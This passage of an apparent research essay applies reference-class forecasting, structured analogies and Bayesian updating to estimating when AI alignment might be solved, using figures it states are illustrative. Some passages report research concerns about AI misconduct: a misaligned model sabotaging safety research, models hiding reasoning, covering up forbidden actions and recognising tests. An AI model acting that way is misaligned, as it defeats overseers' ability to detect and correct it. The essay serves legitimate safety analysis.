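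The shared feature should also affect the outcome. Suppose a forecaster finds 40 dangerous technologies, 20 with survivable failures and 20 without. Engineers made 16 of the first group safe within 50 years, but only 6 of the second. Whether alignment's failures will be survivable then matters, because the base rate is 80% if they are and 30% if they aren't. If the counts had been 16 and 15, the two sides could stop arguing about that feature and look for another. A difference in rates may have some other cause, such as bigger budgets for the first group, so the forecaster should also be able to explain how the feature makes a technology safer. In this example, survivable failures help because engineers can study a failure only if they survive it.

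Finally, the forecaster can ask whether the person using a comparison would change their mind if it pointed the other way. Someone who cites aviation as grounds for optimism should become less hopeful on learning that, at aviation's pace, a millionfold improvement would take 150 years. Someone who cites perpetual motion should become more hopeful if most problems that went decades without a proof of solvability were eventually solved. Ideally, the forecaster asks before anyone looks up the record, and writes down which cases count and what result would change the person's mind. If the person says that no result would, the comparison may still help explain their view, but the forecaster should not use it to estimate the probability.

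## Testing methods for choosing comparison cases

Several forecasting methods require people to list comparison cases and record their outcomes before making a forecast. Researchers have tested these methods on questions such as how a strike would end or how much a film would earn. Most of the tests are small, and none concerns a problem that took decades to solve.

### Structured analogies

People who forecast from analogies often stop at the first one that supports what they expect. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of US officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. They relied only on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site. The port had not operated long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

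In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method, an administrator describes the new situation and lists its possible outcomes. Each expert recalls as many similar cases as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which of the listed outcomes it implies. The administrator then follows a fixed rule and predicts the outcome implied by the case the expert rated most similar. In one completed questionnaire about a hostile takeover of a phone company, the expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The rule therefore predicted that the bid would succeed at about the price offered, as the bank takeover had.

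Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a military standoff over a dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would be right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same results.

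| Source of the forecasts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who recalled one case | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Experts who recalled two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The last rows don't prove that recalling more cases improves forecasts, because experts who recalled several may have known more about that kind of conflict. However, experts with at least five years of general experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

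The comparison with unaided judgment also has a weakness. Green and Armstrong did not assign all the experts at random, and they counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts could not think of any analogy. Moving those forecasts back into the structured group lowers its accuracy to about 42%, while the remaining unaided forecasts are about 33% accurate, so the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 9.

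The problem is clearest in the dam standoff. Structured analogies scored 92% on it and unaided judgment 50%, but all eight "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had looked for analogies and found none. That conflict and a pay dispute in professional sport account for about three-quarters of the method's total advantage. The method probably helps, but eight conflicts are too few to show how much.

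Green and Armstrong also compared different ways of turning the analogies into a forecast. Four rules that pooled all 210 analogies were right only 39–40% of the time, less often than the rule of using the closest case. The forecasts experts made after listing their analogies were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas using the closest case would have been right 45% of the time.

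### Later tests with fewer precedents

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tried a simpler version on two government policies with hardly any precedent, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another 20 used analogies, recalling only about one each, and made the final forecasts themselves instead of leaving them to a rule.

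Across five forecasting questions, such as what share of students would buy a laptop, using analogies instead of unaided judgment reduced the average percentage error from 95% to 87%. Analogies did worse on two of the five questions, and most of the improvement came from one, about how many weeks it would take half the eligible students to join the scheme. Without that question, analogies increased the average error from 65% to 72%.

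A group of five experts who met over dinner and pooled their analogies did much better, with an average error of 43%. But this was a single group, and all five members had high expertise. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who discussed the conflicts with others did no better than those who worked alone.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students to forecast how many objectives a disguised space mission would achieve. There were five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The students were right 22.6% of the time without aid and 27.3% with analogies. These percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the higher score may reflect only that fewer students answered the second time.

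Discussion groups drawn from the same students were right 57.1% of the time, which matches four groups out of seven. If each group had a 27% chance of being right, there would still be about a 9% chance of four or more out of seven being right. The groups also had internet access and were answering a question their members had already seen.

Litsiou and colleagues cite a more favourable review by Armstrong and Green, who found that structured analogies reduced error by an average of 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. But the two later experiments suggest that the method does little to improve accuracy when people recall few cases and make the final forecast themselves.

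### Weighting cases by similarity

Averaging works better for quantities such as revenue, because cases that are too high can offset cases that are too low. The forecaster multiplies each past result by its similarity rating, adds the products and divides by the sum of the ratings:

forecast = Σ(similarity × result) / Σ(similarity)

Suppose three earlier films earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and people rate their similarity to a new film as 8, 4 and 3. Weighting the earnings by similarity gives a forecast of (8 × 100 + 4 × 40 + 3 × 20) / 15, or $68 million. The plain average is $53 million, and using only the most similar film would give $100 million.

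Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that this method forecast film revenues better than regression models, which estimate revenue from a film's measurable features. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, describe a test on 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers, who had no project to defend, read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other features, then rated its similarity to earlier films. The resulting forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

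Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies, and found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar experiment. A group first forecast the return on one of its own investments by tracing the steps needed to meet its targets, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then rated the investment against categories of similar ones and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the closest matches.

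Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* gives a smaller gap in its account of a private-equity study, where investors expected 50% higher returns on their own deals than on similar outside deals. Neither account reports what the investments eventually earned. The gap is good evidence of inconsistency and probably of optimism, but it doesn't by itself show that the lower forecast was right.

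### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger test. It competed in four forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probabilistic reasoning, which included how to find a comparison class and its base rate.

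Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6–11%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. The training helped in all four years, but the gain on a typical question was small. For example, a 70% forecast of an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A 10% improvement lowers that to 0.162, the score for a forecast of about 71.5%.

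The lesson on comparison classes can't explain all of the improvement, because the same training also covered averaging estimates, updating on new evidence, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, without the lesson on comparison classes. That group improved by 11%, about the same as the 10% for the group trained in probabilistic reasoning.

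In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes were more accurate than others, even after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. But better forecasters may have ticked that box more often. Forecasts marked as post-mortems were less accurate, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. To measure the effect of comparison classes, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to the full training or to the same training without comparison classes.

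### Large projects and disagreeing classes

By 2005 the American Planning Association had endorsed reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg had developed from a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works. His records of large projects show that planners' errors run mostly in one direction, which makes the errors partly correctable. For the rail projects described earlier, with their average overrun of 44.7% and standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was

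√(44.7² + 38.4²) = 59% of the budget

Adding 44.7% to every budget would have removed the average error and reduced the typical error by about a third, to 38%. This is a best case because the 44.7% average comes from the same projects being corrected.

Adding the 20.4% average overrun for roads to every rail budget would have left a typical error of 45%, almost a quarter lower than with no correction. Even the wrong class helps when both classes show that planners are too optimistic. This doesn't carry over to alignment, where some rival classes suggest that researchers are too optimistic and others that they are too pessimistic.

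Daniel Kahneman discussed how to choose a reference class in a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. A director's next film, for example, could be compared with the director's earlier films or with others in the same genre. He deferred to Flyvbjerg as the expert and guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise using several classes. If their forecasts roughly agree, the result is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking."

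This is sensible advice, but it leaves the further thinking undefined. Agreement between the classes is also reassuring only if they don't share a bias, and the three estimates for mathematical conjectures did share one.

### Extending the results to alignment

The tests mostly used questions that had close precedents and could be answered within weeks, months or a few years. Half of the eligible students joined the laptop scheme in 3.5 weeks, and each Good Judgment tournament lasted about nine months. Films and rail lines take longer to make, but forecasters can compare them with many earlier ones. They come much closer than alignment does to meeting Yudkowsky's condition that a new case should differ from past cases no more than past cases differ from each other.

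Tetlock himself sees limits to what training can do. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, advise companies not to spend effort on improving predictions that are "entirely straightforward or seemingly impossible". A date for solving alignment may belong in the second group. Courtney and colleagues are more hopeful about unfamiliar decisions, and recommend relying on past cases when executives don't know what causes success and can't predict the range of outcomes. That may be the best method available for such decisions, but their film test doesn't show that the method works in those conditions, because a studio has plenty of similar films to study.

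McKinsey Quarterly claims that forecasters can find a reference class even for ground-breaking innovations. Its example is the music company EMI, which entered the market for medical scanners in the 1970s, lost money and eventually left. But a writer who already knows that EMI failed can easily pick a class that points to failure. In a fair test, a forecaster would have to choose the class using only what EMI knew at the time.

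Some of the procedural lessons plausibly apply to alignment. Forecasters should look for several cases, record their outcomes and similarities, and choose a rule before calculating the answer. These steps guard against stopping at a convenient case or ignoring one's own evidence, which people can do on any subject. It also seems worth asking people who have worked on reactor safety or cryptography to describe those cases, since direct experience helped in the conflict study.

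We can't infer from the measured gains that structured analogies would raise the accuracy of an alignment forecast from 32% to 46%, or that similarity weighting would make it twice as accurate. Following the closest case is also risky when no case is close, because people who disagree about whether aviation or computer security is closest would get opposite forecasts.

Similarity weighting reduces this disagreement but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, one class gives an 80% chance of success and two each give 20%. An optimist who rates their similarity as 9, 2 and 2 gets a forecast of 62%, while a pessimist who rates them 2, 9 and 9 gets 26%. As in the film study, a forecaster could ask people with no stake in the dispute to rate the cases from short descriptions that leave out the outcomes. Famous cases would have to be disguised, because almost anyone would recognise the Apollo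 programme. Even then, some raters might recognise them, since experts in Green and Armstrong's study correctly identified a disguised conflict eight times.

Researchers could test these methods on longer-term questions by using problems that were open in, say, 1950. They would give forecasters disguised descriptions of the problems and only the comparison cases known then, and check the forecasts against what happened. If the true accuracies were 46% and 32%, a study would need about 190 independent forecasts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many forecasts about the same few problems would not be enough, because their errors would tend to be correlated.

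## Building a prior for alignment step by step

A forecaster can combine the earlier corrections into one procedure. This lets other people see each assumption and replace it with their own, although it won't show which comparison is right.

1. Write down the event that counts as a solution, and the deadline.
2. Name the candidate reference classes, and the reason for each, before looking up any outcomes.
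3. Fix a rule for drawing cases and keep every case it selects.
4. Correct the durations for fame, late records and problems that are still open.
5. Adjust for past effort and for changed conditions.
6. Weight the classes and allow for the chance that no solution exists.
7. Update on direct evidence, then report a range and the assumptions that drive it.

The example below estimates the chance that researchers solve a problem like alignment within ten years, by December 2036. It relies partly on the invented population of 800 easy and 200 hard problems, so its results should not be quoted as a forecast.

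### The event and the candidate classes

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the problem as solved only if, among other things, people can get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent AI agents. It rejects a stricter standard, under which people would happily give an AI almost unlimited power. Even the weaker standard can't be met before superintelligence exists, so if no such system has been built by 2036, alignment can't count as solved by then, however good the methods are.

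A forecaster who wants to keep these two questions separate could write: "By 5 December 2036, at least two of three outside evaluators, named today, agree that a published method would let people use a superintelligent agent without losing control of it." Anyone could check this forecast against the evaluators' public answers, even if the evaluators turn out to be wrong about the method.

The first candidate class is notable mathematical conjectures, included because alignment may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. Bergal suggests that the time needed to solve mathematical problems may inform a prior for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that the two are alike. The second class is research problems in general, both easy and hard, included because nobody knows which kind alignment is. There is no good record of how long such problems stay unsolved, so the example population is used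 instead.

A third candidate is engineering. In a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso compares alignment to building bridges, where engineers learn from each collapse how to build better ones. He expects each aligned model to help align its successor, which will be only slightly smarter. Evan Hubinger replies that this is the main hope, but that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, even if it couldn't take over the world. Bridges don't help design their successors, so their record can't show how likely this is.

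The bridge comparison also lacks a clear solution date for calculating a ten-year rate, so the example leaves it out. Anyone who accepts Garriga-Alonso's argument should therefore expect the results below to be too pessimistic.

In a real forecast, the next step would be to draw cases at random from old journals. The conjecture figures here come from Wikipedia lists instead, so they need to be corrected for the lists' bias toward famous conjectures.

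### The ten-year calculations

| Class and assumption | Calculation | Solved within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures, Bergal's half-life of 117 years | 1 − 2^(−10/117) | 6% |
| Conjectures, Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year | 1 − e^(−0.01 × 10) | 10% |
| The same, if the list lacks 60 solved conjectures | 1 − e^(−0.0286 × 10) | 25% |
| Example population, after 25 years of full effort | (5.4 × 86.5% + 155.8 × 9.5%) / 161.2 | 12% |
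| Example population, after 25 years at a tenth of full effort, with full effort from now on | (485 × 86.5% + 195 × 9.5%) / 680 | 64% |

The third row uses the earlier estimate that 60 missing solutions would raise the yearly rate from about 1% to 2.9%. In the last two rows, 86.5% is the chance that researchers solve an easy problem in ten years of full effort, and 9.5% is the chance for a hard one. Twenty-five years at a tenth of full effort equal 2.5 years of full effort, which leaves 485 easy problems and 195 hard ones open.

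The 64% depends on assumptions about both past and future effort. If effort stays at a tenth of the full level, the next ten years amount to one year of full effort and the chance is 13%. If today's staffing counts as full effort and continues, and past work equals about six years at that level, the chance is 53%.

The fame correction in the third row also depends on how much work alignment has already had. If mathematicians solved most of the missing conjectures within 25 years, adding them raises the solution rate for young problems but hardly changes it for problems that have already lasted longer. The correction therefore matters to a forecaster who thinks alignment has had little work so far, but very little to one who thinks it has had 25 years of full effort.

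### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose a pessimist puts 80% of the weight on conjectures and 20% on the example population, accepts the 1% rate as published, and thinks alignment has had 25 years of full effort. An optimist reverses the weights, assumes the list omits 60 solved conjectures, and thinks the level of past effort was a tenth of its future level.

- Pessimist: 0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 12.1% = 10.0%
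- Optimist: 0.2 × 24.9% + 0.8 × 64.4% = 56.5%

We can explain the gap of 46.5 percentage points by replacing the pessimist's assumptions with the optimist's one at a time. The effect of each change depends on the order, so the table shows how many points each adds when made first, when made last, and on average.

| Assumption that changes | Added if it changes first | Added if it changes last | Average |
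|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the classes | 1.5 | 23.7 | 12.6 |
| Effect of fame on the list | 12.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Past effort | 10.5 | 41.8 | 26.2 |

On average, the choice of class explains about a quarter of the gap, and the assumptions about fame and effort explain the rest. Under the pessimist's assumptions, the two classes give almost the same answer, 10% and 12%, so arguing about which is the better comparison could move the forecast by only 1.5 points. The choice of class matters much more once both people agree that alignment has had little effort, so they would do better to start by counting the person-years spent on it.

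Other classes or weights would give a different split. Two people could agree completely about past effort and still reach very different estimates because they disagree about whether alignment is more like aviation or perpetual motion. It is worth repeating the calculation for each dispute, because people often argue about whichever assumption is easiest to put into words, which may not be the one that divides them.

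The weights should come from similarity ratings, as in the film study. The forecaster also has to choose between two published rates for the conjecture class. If the pessimist uses Bergal's rate instead of Hisano and Sornette's, the forecast falls from 10% to 7%.

### Changed conditions and problems with no solution

Both forecasts so far assume that research continues without much help from AI. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* suggests that many nearly aligned, human-level AI systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work within a few years. People would still have to plan the work, check it and repeat the important experiments.

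Suppose half the remaining work is checkable and AI does that half ten times faster. Ten years then achieve what would otherwise have taken

10 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 18.2 years

Using 18.2 years instead of 10 in the same calculations raises the pessimist's forecast to 17% and the optimist's to 67%.

The problem may also have no solution. Suppose both people gave this a 10% chance before anyone started work. Failure so far should raise that figure. If *S* is the share of solvable problems that would still be open by now, the chance that no solution exists is

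0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *S*)

In the example population, 16% of the problems are still open after 25 years of full effort, so the chance of impossibility rises from 10% to 41%. At a tenth of full effort, 68% are still open, so the chance rises only to 14%. For conjectures, the chance of impossibility is 12% under the pessimist's assumptions and 11% under the optimist's, because conjectures usually stay open for a long time.

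Each forecaster has to multiply each class's chance of success by the chance that a solution exists. That lowers the pessimist's total from 17% to 14% and the optimist's from 67% to 58%. If both had started with a 30% chance of impossibility, the totals would have been 10% and 42%. Someone who takes Roman Yampolskiy's doubts seriously can therefore lower a forecast substantially without changing the reference classes.

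### Direct evidence from late 2026

The prior is now 14% for the pessimist and 58% for the optimist. Direct evidence about alignment updates it by Bayes' rule, as the problem's age did.

One piece of evidence is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also says the argument could fail if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

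METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

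The low rating is poor evidence that alignment is going well, because weak models would be fairly safe whether or not anyone could align strong ones. The doubts about detection are more relevant to the forecast, since a field that can't tell whether a model is misaligned will struggle to show that it has solved the problem. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

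A second piece of evidence is a change in priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. For years its main goal was to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explained that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

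Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, which counts against the most ambitious way to check one. But tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Hubinger had hoped for something like this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, because he saw no fundamental reason why models' internal workings should get harder to inspect as models improve.

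Some of this was also already known, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A forecaster who lowered an estimate in response to that paper should not lower it again by the full amount for the same reason.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the METR review is 1.5 times as likely if alignment will still be unsolved in 2036, and that the interpretability change is 1.2 times as likely. If the two were independent, the odds of a solution would fall by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. But both partly reflect the same difficulty, that people can't easily tell what Anthropic's newest models are doing. A combined factor of 1.5 is more reasonable:

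| Forecaster | Before the evidence | Odds | Odds divided by 1.5 | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 14% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Optimist | 58% | 1.40 | 0.93 | 48% |

### Why a weak prior should yield quickly

The changes in the table are modest because the evidence is weak. Stronger evidence should quickly outweigh a prior like this one, which depends on a few loose comparisons.

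Suppose two forecasters both give a safety method a 30% chance of still working on the next, much stronger generation of models. One has 100 close precedents, 30 of which worked. The other has only loose comparisons and treats them as worth three cases, with 0.9 successes. Researchers then test five methods, chosen in advance, and four still work. The first forecaster raises the estimate to (30 + 4) / (100 + 5), or 32%. The second raises it to (0.9 + 4) / (3 + 5), or 61%.

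Anyone forecasting alignment is in the second position. A forecaster who held on to such a prior after several good tests would be trusting a guess about bridges or conjectures over observations of AI systems.

But those tests have to be informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. If a model would get the same score whether or not it was aligned, the score should not change the forecast.

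Hubinger recommends experiments that could provide much better evidence. Researchers deliberately train a fault into a model, such as a hidden aim, so that they know the right answer when they test whether their methods can detect and remove it. Suppose auditors who didn't know which models were faulty found every one, and did so again with a much stronger generation. If this result were ten times as likely if alignment will be solved by 2036 as if it won't, the pessimist's forecast would rise from 10% to 52% and the optimist's from 48% to 90%. They would still disagree, but each forecast would have risen by about 40 points.

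### Reporting the range

The forecaster can now report a 10% to 48% chance of solving alignment by December 2036. Past effort affects this range most, followed by the choice of reference class, and a higher chance that alignment is impossible would lower both ends. Reporting only the average, about 29%, would hide the range and its causes, and readers might mistake that figure for a measurement.

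A solution within ten years may also come too late. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* gives a fairly hopeful estimate of the difficulty, but its author thinks the field very likely won't finish before superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and alignment is solved at a constant rate that matches the probabilities above. The chance that the solution comes first is then 5% for the pessimist and 27% for the optimist. People deciding whether to pause AI development need these probabilities more than the ten-year ones.

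### A checklist for other people's arguments

Few people who compare alignment to a famous problem will have done these calculations. A reader can still check the argument with a few questions:

1. **What counts as solved, and by when?** Find out whether "as hard as" refers to years, person-years or the kind of obstacle.
2. **Why this problem?** Ask which other problems the person considered and whether they chose this one before knowing how long it took.
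3. **Would anyone remember it if it had taken a year?** If not, it says little about how long research problems usually last.
4. **What happened to the rest of the class?** The record should include problems that are still open and those that people abandoned.
5. **How much work did it get?** Compare person-years as well as calendar years, and count alignment's age as evidence only once.
6. **Do the old conditions still hold?** Find out how much of the remaining work a computer can check.
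7. **What would change the person's mind?** Ask for a specific result, and roughly how far it would move their estimate.
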